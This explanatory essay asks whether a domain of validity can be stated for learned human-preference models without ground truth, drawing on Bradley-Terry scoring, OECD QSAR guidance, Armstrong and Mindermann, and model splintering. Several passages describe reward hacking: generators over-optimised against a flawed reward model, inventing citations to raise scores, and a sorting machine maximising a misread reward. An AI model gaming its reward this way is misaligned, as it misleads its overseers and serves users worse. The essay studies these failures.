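# The bounded validity of learned models of human preferences: can a domain of trust be stated without ground truth?

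## What is a learned preference model, and what would a stated domain of validity contain?

A preference model, also called a reward model, is a machine-learning model that scores an output, usually a piece of text, to predict how much people would approve of it. It learns from records of human judgements. AI companies use such models to train and test chatbots because much of what they want from an answer, such as tact, clarity or a good joke, has no formula. People can often judge these qualities anyway. For example, most readers can choose between two poems in under a minute, even though nobody has a test for which is better.

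Like every model fitted to data, a preference model does well on some inputs and badly on others. Its domain of validity is the set of inputs and uses for which somebody claims that its scores are accurate within a stated tolerance. Physicists and chemists routinely state such domains because they have ground truth, meaning a record of the quantity that does not depend on the model under test, such as a thermometer reading or a count of dead fish. It is much less clear what could serve as ground truth for human preferences, and scholars dispute whether people have settled preferences to record.

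### From comparisons to scores

Training starts with a pile of comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt and two responses and picks the one they like better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, sets out the usual way to turn such picks into scores, which goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge picking A over B equals A's share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is e raised to a score s, this becomes

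P(A over B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If one response has a score of 2.0 and another has 1.0, the difference is 1. Since e^−1 is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the first response. A difference of two points gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

The scorer is normally a language model with an added layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token (a word or word fragment) of the response into a single number. During training the network scores both responses, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's pick. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked the first response and 1.31 if they picked the second. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, usually in a single pass through the data because further passes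 tend to overfit.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 73% and the loss unchanged. The comparisons therefore cannot distinguish a model that gives 2 and 1 from one that gives 102 and 101, and the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. If a model gives 7 to a pasta recipe and 3 to a piece of tax advice, its training data does not determine which is the better answer to its question. A comparison also does not record whether either response was good, since the less bad of two wrong answers is still preferred.

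The formula also rests on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in that number matters, and who did the labelling makes no difference. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for each pair. Or suppose half the labellers pick A nine times in ten and the other half pick B nine times in ten. The pooled data are evenly split, so the model again predicts 50%, which is off by 40 percentage points for every labeller. Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, says the single number combines many things, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the labeller's culture and the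 interface they used.

### What people do with the scores

Evaluation is the least demanding use of a preference model. A developer has a fixed set of outputs and wants to know which of two systems wrote the better ones. The scores do not alter the outputs. The model's inputs differ from its training data only to the extent that the new systems write differently from those that produced the training data (a distribution shift). A few badly mistaken scores have little effect on the average.

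In best-of-K selection, a system generates K outputs and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. This makes the model's errors matter more, because selection favours outputs that the model overrates. Suppose one output in a hundred has a flaw that the preference model rewards, so that it outscores every sound output. An evaluator who scores one random output meets the flaw 1% of the time. A flawed output is selected about 15% of the time when K is 16, about 63% when K is 100, and almost always when K is 1,000. The preference model is the same in all of these cases, but the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard somebody selects or trains outputs for a high score, has changed.

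Reinforcement learning goes further than best-of-K selection because it changes the generator. The training procedure samples outputs, scores them, adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and repeats this over many rounds. Best-of-K can only find what the original generator was already likely to write. A high-scoring flaw that appears once in a million outputs is selected in about one of every ten thousand best-of-100 attempts. Under reinforcement learning, a single sample with that flaw, or with part of it, is enough to make the next one more likely, and the flaw can become typical of the generator's output. By then the preference model is scoring text unlike anything its labellers saw. Researchers have measured the resulting over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after what it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

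A domain of validity for a preference model must specify more than a set of texts. Lambert calls accuracy on comparisons "a proxy for a proxy", because developers train the model to classify pairs and then judge it by the system it helped to produce.

### What a domain statement has to fix

Here is an invented example of a complete claim. For English-language cooking questions with answers under 500 words, the model predicts which of two answers a majority of adult home cooks in Britain would choose. The developer is 95% confident that the model is right on at least 80% of pairs. The claim covers outputs from a named generator, each selected as the best of at most 16.

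Each part of the statement is necessary. If it doesn't specify the inputs, someone will apply the model to medical questions. If it doesn't specify the people, the prediction could describe no one's preferences, as in the evenly split sample above. The quantity claimed has to be something a person could in principle get wrong, such as which answer a majority would choose. "Quality" doesn't meet that requirement, at least until someone explains how to observe it. The statement also has to specify the conditions of the choice, because cooks may choose differently at a glance than they would after cooking both dishes.

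The tolerance needs care because an average can hide low accuracy on particular topics. A model can be right on 80% of cooking questions overall but on only 20% of those about preserving meat. Confidence is separate from tolerance. A developer who finds 84% accuracy on 400 fresh comparisons can claim 80% with about the stated confidence, but only if the comparisons are drawn at random from the inputs the claim covers and judged by the people it covers. If the claim covers best-of-16 winners, the developer has to test on best-of-16 winners.

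Published documentation falls well short of this. The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* (2024), a preference model that led a public ranking in October 2024, specifies English conversations of up to 4,096 tokens as inputs. It correctly adds that scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. It reports 94.1% overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, with 98.1% on reasoning and 85.7% on a category of harder chat questions. These results cover one benchmark and don't establish a tolerance for a described population of inputs. NVIDIA mentions filtering, ranking and reinforcement learning as uses but sets no limit on the optimization pressure in any of them. On a separate form about the model, NVIDIA answers "Not Applicable" to a question about which groups it has tested for comparable outcomes.

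It matters whose preferences a model predicts, as the same model card shows. NVIDIA compared its model with a rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on the harder chat questions. Where humans had decided the right answers, the two models were within 2.2 percentage points of each other. Where the language model GPT-4 had decided them, NVIDIA's model trailed by 10.8 to 19.2 points. NVIDIA says the rival predicted GPT-4's judgements better because it had been trained partly on them. NVIDIA has an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. If it is right, a single accuracy figure for the category mixes agreement with humans and agreement with GPT-4.

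### Domains that measurement can settle

Newtonian mechanics is an example of a model with a finished domain statement. Newton's formula for momentum is mass times velocity. Special relativity, which experiments support, divides this by √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. Newton's formula therefore gives a momentum that is too low by 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light and by 13% at half of it. Anyone who accepts an error of 1% can use it up to about 14% of the speed of light, or 42,000 kilometres a second. The Earth goes round the Sun at 30 kilometres a second, where the error is about five parts in a billion. Very small bodies and very strong gravity set other limits. Two of the phrases from the cooking example are unnecessary here, because no population's taste is involved and planets do not change their speed in response to the formula's results.

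Newton's equations do not contain the speed of light, so a physicist in 1800 who understood them perfectly could not have derived the limit of their validity from them. That limit came from later measurements and a better theory.

Chemists usually have data but no better theory. A quantitative structure–activity relationship, or QSAR, is a formula that predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from features of its molecule, so that regulators can judge substances nobody has tested. Member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, agreed in *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) that such a formula should come with a defined endpoint (the property predicted), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures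 of fit and predictive power and, if possible, an account of the mechanism. The need for a defined endpoint is also relevant to preference models. OECD members noted that different protocols can give different values for a property with the same name, and human approval has that problem at least as badly.

The OECD's 2007 guidance defines a model's applicability domain as the space of chemical structures and responses in which the model predicts with a given reliability. Its simplest example is a line fitted to the narcotic effect of five alcohols: ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol lies inside the domain because it belongs to the same family and its molecular weight is between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both lie outside.

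With several features, a simple range no longer suffices. One common method computes each chemical's leverage, a measure of its distance from the centre of the training set. The usual warning value is 3p/n, where n is the number of training chemicals and p is the number of features plus one. The OECD gives the example of a model of toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish. The model has 86 training chemicals and one feature, how readily a chemical dissolves in octanol (an oily alcohol) rather than in water, so the warning value is 3 × 2/86, or 0.07. Six of the training chemicals exceed it, as do two of the eight chemicals held back for testing. In a one-feature model, a chemical's leverage is 1/n plus its squared distance from the training mean divided by the sum of the squared distances for all training chemicals, so the rule flags any chemical more than √5, or about 2.24, standard deviations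 from the mean.

This border is useful because computing it requires no toxicity data for the new chemical. But it has meaning only because someone measured how well the formula predicts inside it, which required toxicity tests on fish. The formula can still fail for chemicals inside the border. The OECD cites the case of esters that carry a halogen atom. Adding a halogen to a plain carbon chain doesn't change how the chemical acts on fish, and simple esters act in the same mild way. However, a halogen right next to the ester's carbonyl group makes the molecule react with the fish's own large molecules, which raises toxicity drastically. Such a chemical can have ordinary leverage. The guidance therefore promises no certainty inside the domain, and describes a trade-off in which a wider domain means lower overall reliability.

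Regulators have since added a second check. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), assessors examine each prediction as well as the model, because experience has shown that a valid model can still give unacceptable predictions. If a substance is clearly outside the domain, they should set the prediction aside unless someone can justify keeping it. A standard reinforcement-learning run has no such step, so whatever the preference model returns goes straight into the next update.

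### Models that nobody can check yet

All of this depends on outcomes. In *Escape from model-land*, an essay on simulation models in economics, weather and climate, Thompson and Smith (2019) ask what to do without them. "Model-land" is their name for the state of mind in which a modeller treats the simulation as perfect and its frequencies as real-world probabilities. They describe two ways out. One, for "weather-like" tasks, is to forecast repeatedly, compare each forecast with what happened, and learn how far ahead the model is worth consulting. The Start Network, a group of humanitarian organisations, has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to allocate it. For heatwaves in Pakistan, forecasts proved reliable several days ahead, which gives relief workers a domain of validity, stated in time, that they can act on.

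"Climate-like" tasks allow no such record, because the outcome arrives long after the decision. Forecasters must rely instead on expert judgement, informed by how well the model reproduces the past. Thompson and Smith give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts judged that the global temperature in 2100 had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside the range that their models gave as 90% likely. People who knew the models well therefore thought a miss more than three times as likely as the models implied. This too is a forecast with a statement of its limits, but its authority comes from the experts. Thompson and Smith also acknowledge that tests on data the modeller already has can easily show that a model is inadequate, but have little power to show that it is adequate.

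Preference models fall partly into each of the two cases. They are like weather models in that a developer can hire labellers tomorrow and check whether the model predicts their picks. But developers mostly want the score to represent more than a labeller's quick pick. They want it to hold for people nobody asked, for answers too long or too technical for a labeller to judge, and for text that will exist only once reinforcement learning has produced it. Thompson and Smith list among their questions for modellers whether the system responds to the forecasts, and here it does by design, because reinforcement learning uses the scores to change what text is produced.

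Climate scientists also have the advantage that their predictions for 2100 can eventually be checked against thermometer readings. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), by contrast, defines failure using a "true implicit human reward function" that appears in the mathematics but that nobody has observed. A preference model fails if its ranking of two responses flips after a change that leaves the human ranking as it was. One of the changes tested adds a warning to the better response, saying that it may be harmful or misleading, and a reassurance to the worse one. A flip then counts as a failure only if people would still prefer the first response with the warning attached. Perhaps they would, but finding out would mean asking them, which would produce more judgements of the kind the model learned from. The question for preferences is whether anyone can honestly state the tolerance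 and confidence in a domain statement on that kind of evidence alone.

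## Is there a ground truth about what people prefer?

Calling a preference model accurate assumes there is something for it to be accurate about. Researchers hold three views of what that is, and the choice among them affects what checking the model can achieve.

Many assume that people have true preferences that nobody can observe directly. *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, for example, refers to a "true implicit human reward function". Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, posits a "deliberative reward", the evaluation a developer would want labellers to give once they had taken in everything relevant. If such preferences exist, the claim "this model ranks 80% of pairs correctly" is true or false, even though nobody can look up the answer.

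Others add that human judgements reveal part of people's true preferences, and try to establish which part. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows what each kind of data leaves undetermined. A checker can then test a model on what the data determine, but not on the rest.

There may also be no single correct answer, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue about many individual ratings in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. For example, both "yes" and "no" may be correct answers to whether a comment is toxic. An accuracy figure then means nothing until somebody picks a standard, such as the majority vote of a named group.

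### Goals and mistakes that produce the same behaviour

What people do is evidence of what they want, but people make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both their goals and how well they pursue them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, a reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so further observation can't help.

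Suppose Ann orders tea whenever a café offers tea and coffee. She may be rational and prefer tea, with a reward of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee and a planner that picks the higher reward. Or she may be perfectly anti-rational and prefer coffee, with a reward of −1 for tea and 0 for coffee and a planner that picks the lower reward. She orders tea every time in both cases. For any behaviour, reversing both the sign of every reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged. A planner that ignores rewards and always orders tea is compatible with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which has a one-line proof, is that every reward function is compatible with every policy.

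Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show that whatever a helper acting on Ann's behalf does, some compatible reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. For example, suppose the helper must press one of two buttons, each worth between −1 and 1 to Ann. Pressing the wrong one can leave her 2 worse off than pressing the right one. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better.

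Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the correct pair could be identified by choosing the simplest, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the data. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π, because a program that produces p and R needs very little extra code to apply p to R and get π. Several absurd pairs come close to that minimum. One combines a planner that carries out π whatever the reward is with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Negating both parts of the second pair gives a third. Simplicity also fails to distinguish the person's real goals from their exact opposite, since negating the planner and the reward adds only a couple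 of minus signs to the program.

The result has two qualifications. First, program length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the correct pair has a one-character code. Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions hold for languages in which operations like reversing a sign are short, which includes the usual ones. Second, they argue, but do not prove, that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every human bias, such as how much more irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person can change their mind when someone rewords the question. The claim is plausible, but the main point doesn't depend on it, because simplicity isn't much use for finding Ann's preferences if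 it can't determine whether she loves tea or hates it.

People nevertheless guess each other's goals constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not get from observation alone. Observing how someone reasons might help in some cases. In their poker example, Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. Only one hand beats hers, but Bob has been betting as though he has it. If Alice wants money, she called because her cards make her the favourite. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she called because his confidence convinced her that she would lose. These two goals are opposites here. An observer could tell them apart from her reasoning, but only by already knowing which parts of it are about the cards and which are about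 Bob.

Preference models have a normative assumption built in. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that labellers are more likely to pick the response with the higher score. If we multiplied every score by −1 and assumed that labellers were more likely to pick the response with the lower score, the model would make the same predictions, so it would fit any set of comparisons equally well.

A complete reversal is implausible, but smaller versions of the problem are realistic. If labellers pick the more confident of two answers 70% of the time, they may value confidence, or they may value accuracy and be misled by confidence. A preference model trained on their picks will predict their later picks equally well in both cases, but a developer should train a chatbot to sound confident only if the labellers value confidence.

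### How far different data narrow the reward

Skalse and colleagues make the normative assumption explicit by supposing that a true reward exists and that the person providing the data errs in a known way. They group together reward functions that would generate exactly the same data, because no learning method can choose between them, even with infinite data. This ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group leads to the same result in the intended application.

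Demonstrations from a perfect expert narrow down the reward function least, because they show only which actions are best. That is still enough to compute the best policy for the same environment. Comparisons reveal more. If labellers err exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, an analyst who sees each comparison many times can work out the size of every gap in reward from how often each option is chosen. A labeller who never errs would reveal only the order. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 9 and 10. The order is the same in both cases, but a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes gives an average reward of 5, which is better than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second.

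How much of the reward can be recovered also depends on what labellers compare. If they can compare any fragments of behaviour, including a single step with doing nothing, their noisy comparisons determine the reward of every event that can happen. If they compare only whole episodes, the analyst can still shift reward between earlier and later steps and add a constant to every total without changing how episodes compare. A preference model's scores have a similar free constant.

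Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can become serious in another. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability, and the data fix its average reward at 5. X might be worth 10 and Y worth 0, or the other way round. If the same action leads to X 90% of the time after deployment, its average reward is 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with any reward learned from demonstrations, because the old data put no limit on what the learned reward implies wherever the consequences of actions have changed. Combining different kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity, but they find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities.

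Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to err exactly as their theory assumes. Xing studied what happens when labellers pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. In this model, the log-odds that a labeller picks one response over another equal η + βΔ, where Δ is the true difference in quality, β is how much attention the labeller pays and η is a default tendency, such as favouring whichever response comes first. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds; a 73% chance has log-odds of 1.) With η at zero, labels reveal only the product of β and Δ. A 73% split could come from a gap of 1 and full attention, or from a gap of 10 and a tenth of the attention. An even split could mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error hardly anybody noticed. Xing proves that comparisons alone generally cannot separate reward, attention and default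 tendencies, whatever the learning method. Labellers' mistakes therefore cannot reveal the gap sizes they were supposed to unless somebody measures attention too.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A beats B in 55% of comparisons and beats C in 55%, while B beats C in 75%. Perhaps B and C have the same layout, which makes C's mistake stand out, while readers struggle to compare either of them with A. A usually beats both B and C, but a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first if every pair is equally common in the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under this condition the model orders responses by their average win rate, which here is 60% for B and 55% for A. This ordering rule is called the Borda count in voting theory.

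One test for this kind of distortion is to add up the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The sum must be zero if one score per item explains the data, but in the example it is 1.10. Xing ran a test of this kind on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two language models, and found departures from zero too large to be sampling noise. So no single set of scores can represent those votes. The test doesn't show that inattention is the cause, because voters with different tastes can also produce sums that differ from zero.

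### Whether there is a single answer to find

The results above all assume that a person has a true reward function, even if it is hard to find. A more radical view rejects this assumption. Suppose a man who smokes twenty cigarettes a day tells his doctor that he wants to stop. To infer what he wants, an observer first has to decide whether to study the whole man, including a body that depends on nicotine, or only the part of him that plans and talks. The result also depends on the circumstances, since he may want a cigarette after dinner but not in the doctor's office. The observer then needs a method for inferring what he wants from what he says and does, and a rule for cases where his words and actions conflict. Finally, the observer has to extend the answer to things the man has never encountered, such as a drug that removes the craving. Different choices give different answers, and no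 fact about the man makes one set of choices correct.

Lambert's evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy four axioms. Two of the axioms are that preferences never run in a circle and that the person can compare any two options. In Lambert's view, essentially none of the axioms hold for the people who label training data, because their preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on the framing of the question, and can run in circles when the options are complicated. This undermines the usual reason for expecting a single function to exist.

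A good objection to the smoker argument is that it shows only that inferring preferences is hard. A model with adjustable settings for the smoker's beliefs and desires won't predict him perfectly at any setting, but that is true of every simple model of a complicated thing. To show that he has no true preferences, someone would have to show that no setting predicts him even reasonably well, or that several very different settings predict him equally well. The list of choices shows neither. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs come closer, since they predict him perfectly and give him the opposite desires, but almost everyone would reject them on normative grounds.

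The objection is logically right but doesn't much help someone writing a domain statement. Whether or not the smoker has a true preference, the person checking a model has to make each of these choices to get an answer to compare it with. The absence of true preferences would not make optimisation safer either. Warnings about over-optimisation usually start from the favourable assumption that true preferences exist, and show that pursuing an imperfect substitute can still go wrong. Without true preferences, the danger is the same and there is no agreed standard for measuring it. However, inputs on which every reasonable set of choices gives the same answer would be natural candidates for a domain of trust.

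### Human labels as the standard

One practical response is to stop asking about true preferences and treat labellers' choices as the ground truth. A claim that a model predicts what most home cooks in Britain would choose can then be right or wrong. But labellers disagree, and the reasons for their disagreement matter.

Suppose labellers choose between two answers, A and B, and 73% of picks favour A. Two labellers drawn at random will agree about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), and even a perfect model can't predict more than 73% of individual picks. Every labeller might waver and pick A 73% of the time, or 73% of them might always pick A and the rest always pick B. There may be one answer with noise around it in the first case, but in the second, two groups have different preferences and the majority label is wrong for 27% of people. The agreement rate between labellers is the same in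 both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring how consistent each labeller is. If the same people saw the same pair again, their picks would match their earlier ones 61% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

Real labellers differ in both ways. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found high disagreement in the labels of a widely used set of comparisons they had built. In a dataset of perceptual judgements that Xing analysed, some people's choices were six times as sensitive as others' to the same difference.

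*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the better answer can depend on who is asking. It used 2,830 questions from different users about art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human annotators rated both highly for factual accuracy, with averages of 4.94 to 4.99 out of 5 for answers that followed the list and 4.55 to 4.72 for those that avoided it. On the user's own criteria, answers that followed the list averaged 4.84 to 4.93, and those that avoided it averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The best of the preference models tested picked the answer that suited the user 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

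In the main test the models received no information about the user, so they shouldn't be expected to score close to 100%. They beat chance partly because personal criteria overlap with general quality. The answers that ignored the user's list also scored lower on helpfulness, at 4.30 to 4.55, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the others. The best-scoring model was Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the answers. The users themselves never chose between the answers. Ma and colleagues show that two competent answers can suit different people, but not how often ordinary labellers disagree for that reason.

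### Finding out where hidden context matters

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the preference model's input, such as who the labeller is, what instructions they received or a lapse of attention. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out, and poorer students don't hear about money they need.

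Comparisons don't measure how much each user gains or loses from a response. Suppose, for example, that 20% of users are poor and each gains 10 units from reading about the grant, while each of the others loses 1. The average gain is 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the response that mentions it gets the lower score. If each poor user gained only 2 units, the average would be a loss of 0.4, yet every comparison would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover even the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. But if hidden influences vary independently and in the same way for every response, then under mild conditions the ranking by score matches the ranking by average benefit.

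Their method for finding trouble spots, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of picks will favour A. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64%. Training therefore pushes σ up for responses on which labellers contradict one another. A summary figure, r², gives the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. An r² of 1 means that hidden context has no effect.

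Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons. In half of these, labellers had picked the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half the less harmful one. With the simpler version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. So the method detected that something was missing without any information about the labellers' two sets of instructions. A second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. r² drops on the combined data in both versions, but the figures for the same data differ so much that a single r² means little.

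Mixing the instructions had practical effects. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, and counted how often an ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained on helpfulness data, 3.7% for one trained on harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers then ranked responses by the 1st percentile of each response's score distribution, which penalises responses that labellers disagree about. For the second version of their method, this cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%.

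This is a useful warning signal, and it doesn't require a record of who labelled what. However, the researchers already knew the hidden context in this experiment. A developer who finds a wide range of scores in a new dataset won't know whether labellers had different values, read the instructions differently or weren't paying attention. Treating the disagreement as error around a correct answer makes sense only in the last case.

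### Ratings with more than one defensible answer

Even a single careful labeller may find two answers acceptable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons. An instruction can be ambiguous, because it lacks the context that would reveal what the speaker meant, or vague, because it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

Guerdan and colleagues studied how this affects the validation of automated judges, language models that rate other systems' outputs in place of people. Developers usually check a judge by collecting several human ratings for each item, combining them into one "gold" label, and counting how often the judge matches it. Raters normally have to choose a single option, but Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking them for a response set, which contains every option they find reasonable.

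The difference can be large. Suppose 100 people rate a comment for toxicity. For 20 of them only "yes" is reasonable, for 30 only "no", and for 50 either would do. If four-fifths of those 50 choose "yes" when they have to pick one, the comment gets 60 votes for "yes" and its gold label is toxic. If only one-fifth do, it gets 30 votes and the label is not toxic, although nobody's opinion has changed. An automated judge that accepts exactly the same options as the raters, but outputs "no" whenever both fit, would be marked wrong in the first case. Nobody can infer from the votes alone which options the raters found reasonable, because 60 votes for "yes" could also come from 60 people who think that only "yes" is right.

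Guerdan and colleagues tried this with five commercial language models as candidate judges of toxicity in Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The judge that standard validation selected performed 34% worse than the one their own approach selected. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, where the largest shortfall was 31%. Both figures use response sets as the standard, so they won't persuade someone who thinks a forced choice is more revealing. The analysis also assumes all raters make careless errors at the same rate, which is doubtful given how much people differ in Xing's perceptual data.

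Guerdan and colleagues keep the idea of ground truth, but they replace one correct label per item with a distribution that records what share of a population finds each set of options reasonable. A developer can sample that population to test whether a model predicts the distribution. But a content filter still has to allow or block each comment, so somebody has to set a cut-off. In Civil Comments the cut-off is half of the raters, and Guerdan and colleagues point out that this choice is a policy decision.

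## Can the domain of validity be written into the model itself?

Newton's formula for momentum is accurate only at speeds well below that of light, but the formula doesn't include this limit. Similarly, a file of trained weights doesn't include a list of the questions its labellers saw. In both cases somebody has to record the domain of validity in a separate note, which users can lose. Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, proposed a definition of "model" that includes the domain. A machine with such a model might be able to detect when its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

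### The domain as one part of three

Armstrong writes a model as a triple, M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as pressure or colour. E is the set of environments (combinations of feature values) in which the model is supposed to hold. Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. For the ideal gas law, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E contains ordinary temperatures and pressures, and Q predicts any one of the four quantities from the other three.

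E is the domain of validity, but including it in the model doesn't determine what it should contain. Armstrong proposes studying what happens when a better model replaces an old one. He doesn't compare models with a perfect one, partly because nobody has one. Another reason is that an ideal reasoner that started with every possible theory would treat the change from classical to quantum physics as an ordinary update.

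A model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} is a refinement of M if it covers everything M covers and predicts at least as well. A map q, which ignores the new detail, takes some of the new environments to old ones, and every old environment has at least one new environment that maps to it. The predictions of Q*, translated back into the old features, must be at least as good as those of Q by some chosen standard, such as accuracy.

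For example, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 24.9 bar for one mole of any gas in a one-litre bottle at 300 kelvin. The van der Waals equation also accounts for the size of the molecules and how strongly they attract each other. It predicts 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide, so it distinguishes two environments that the ideal gas law treats as one. If an error of 5% is acceptable, the new equation shows that the ideal gas law's domain includes the nitrogen bottle but not the carbon dioxide bottle. However, establishing that the new equation was better required a pressure gauge, and there is no equivalent instrument for preferences.

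### Red cubes and blue eggs

A reward function R assigns a number to each environment. When a better model replaces the old one, someone has to rewrite R in terms of the new features. Armstrong calls the result, R*, a refactoring of R if R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every new environment e* that corresponds to an old one, q(e*). So a refactoring must match the old reward on these environments, but can assign any number to new environments that have no old counterpart.

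Armstrong illustrates this with objects invented by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Rubes are red, smooth cubes, and bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow in the dark. Suppose a factory trains a sorting machine on 60 rubes and 40 bleggs, and a worker gives it one point for each red object. The machine can also detect texture. The red objects in this set are exactly the smooth ones, so counting either red or smooth objects gives 60 points. Any weighted sum of the two counts also gives 60 if the weights add up to 1, as in 3 × red − 2 × smooth. All of these rules are refactorings of the worker's reward.

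The next batch contains 50 rubes, 30 bleggs and 20 red, furred cubes. "Count red" gives 70, "count smooth" gives 50 and the odd rule gives 110. We can't tell from the training batch which rule is right. The choice matters most if the machine can affect what it receives. If red, furred cubes are easy to order, a machine that counts red objects will fill the factory with them, even though they are worthless to anyone who wanted smooth objects.

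A natural refactoring is one that is also simple to express in the new features. Armstrong says that a refinement splinters the reward if there are several natural refactorings and they disagree substantially. New features cause splintering only if there are also cases in which features that used to occur together no longer do. If the machine learns to distinguish red from reddish-purple, but all the reddish-purple objects are otherwise ordinary rubes, the natural refactorings still agree.

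The same thing can happen to a preference model. Suppose that in every labelled comparison the accurate answer cited sources and the inaccurate one didn't. The scores might then track either accuracy or citations, and the difference wouldn't matter until a generator learned to invent citations.

### Splintering as an alarm

Splintering can show that a machine has left its training conditions, even when the feature that changed went unnoticed during training. In the factory, rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium, but suppose nobody had measured the metals during training. The machine later gets a scanner and finds that palladium matched redness perfectly in the training batch. If many rubes outside the factory contain vanadium, "count red" and "count palladium" give different totals there. Developers of preference models could easily run this check on any feature of the text,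 because they can keep the old comparisons and measure new features on them. They can't recover information that nobody recorded, such as how long a labeller spent reading.

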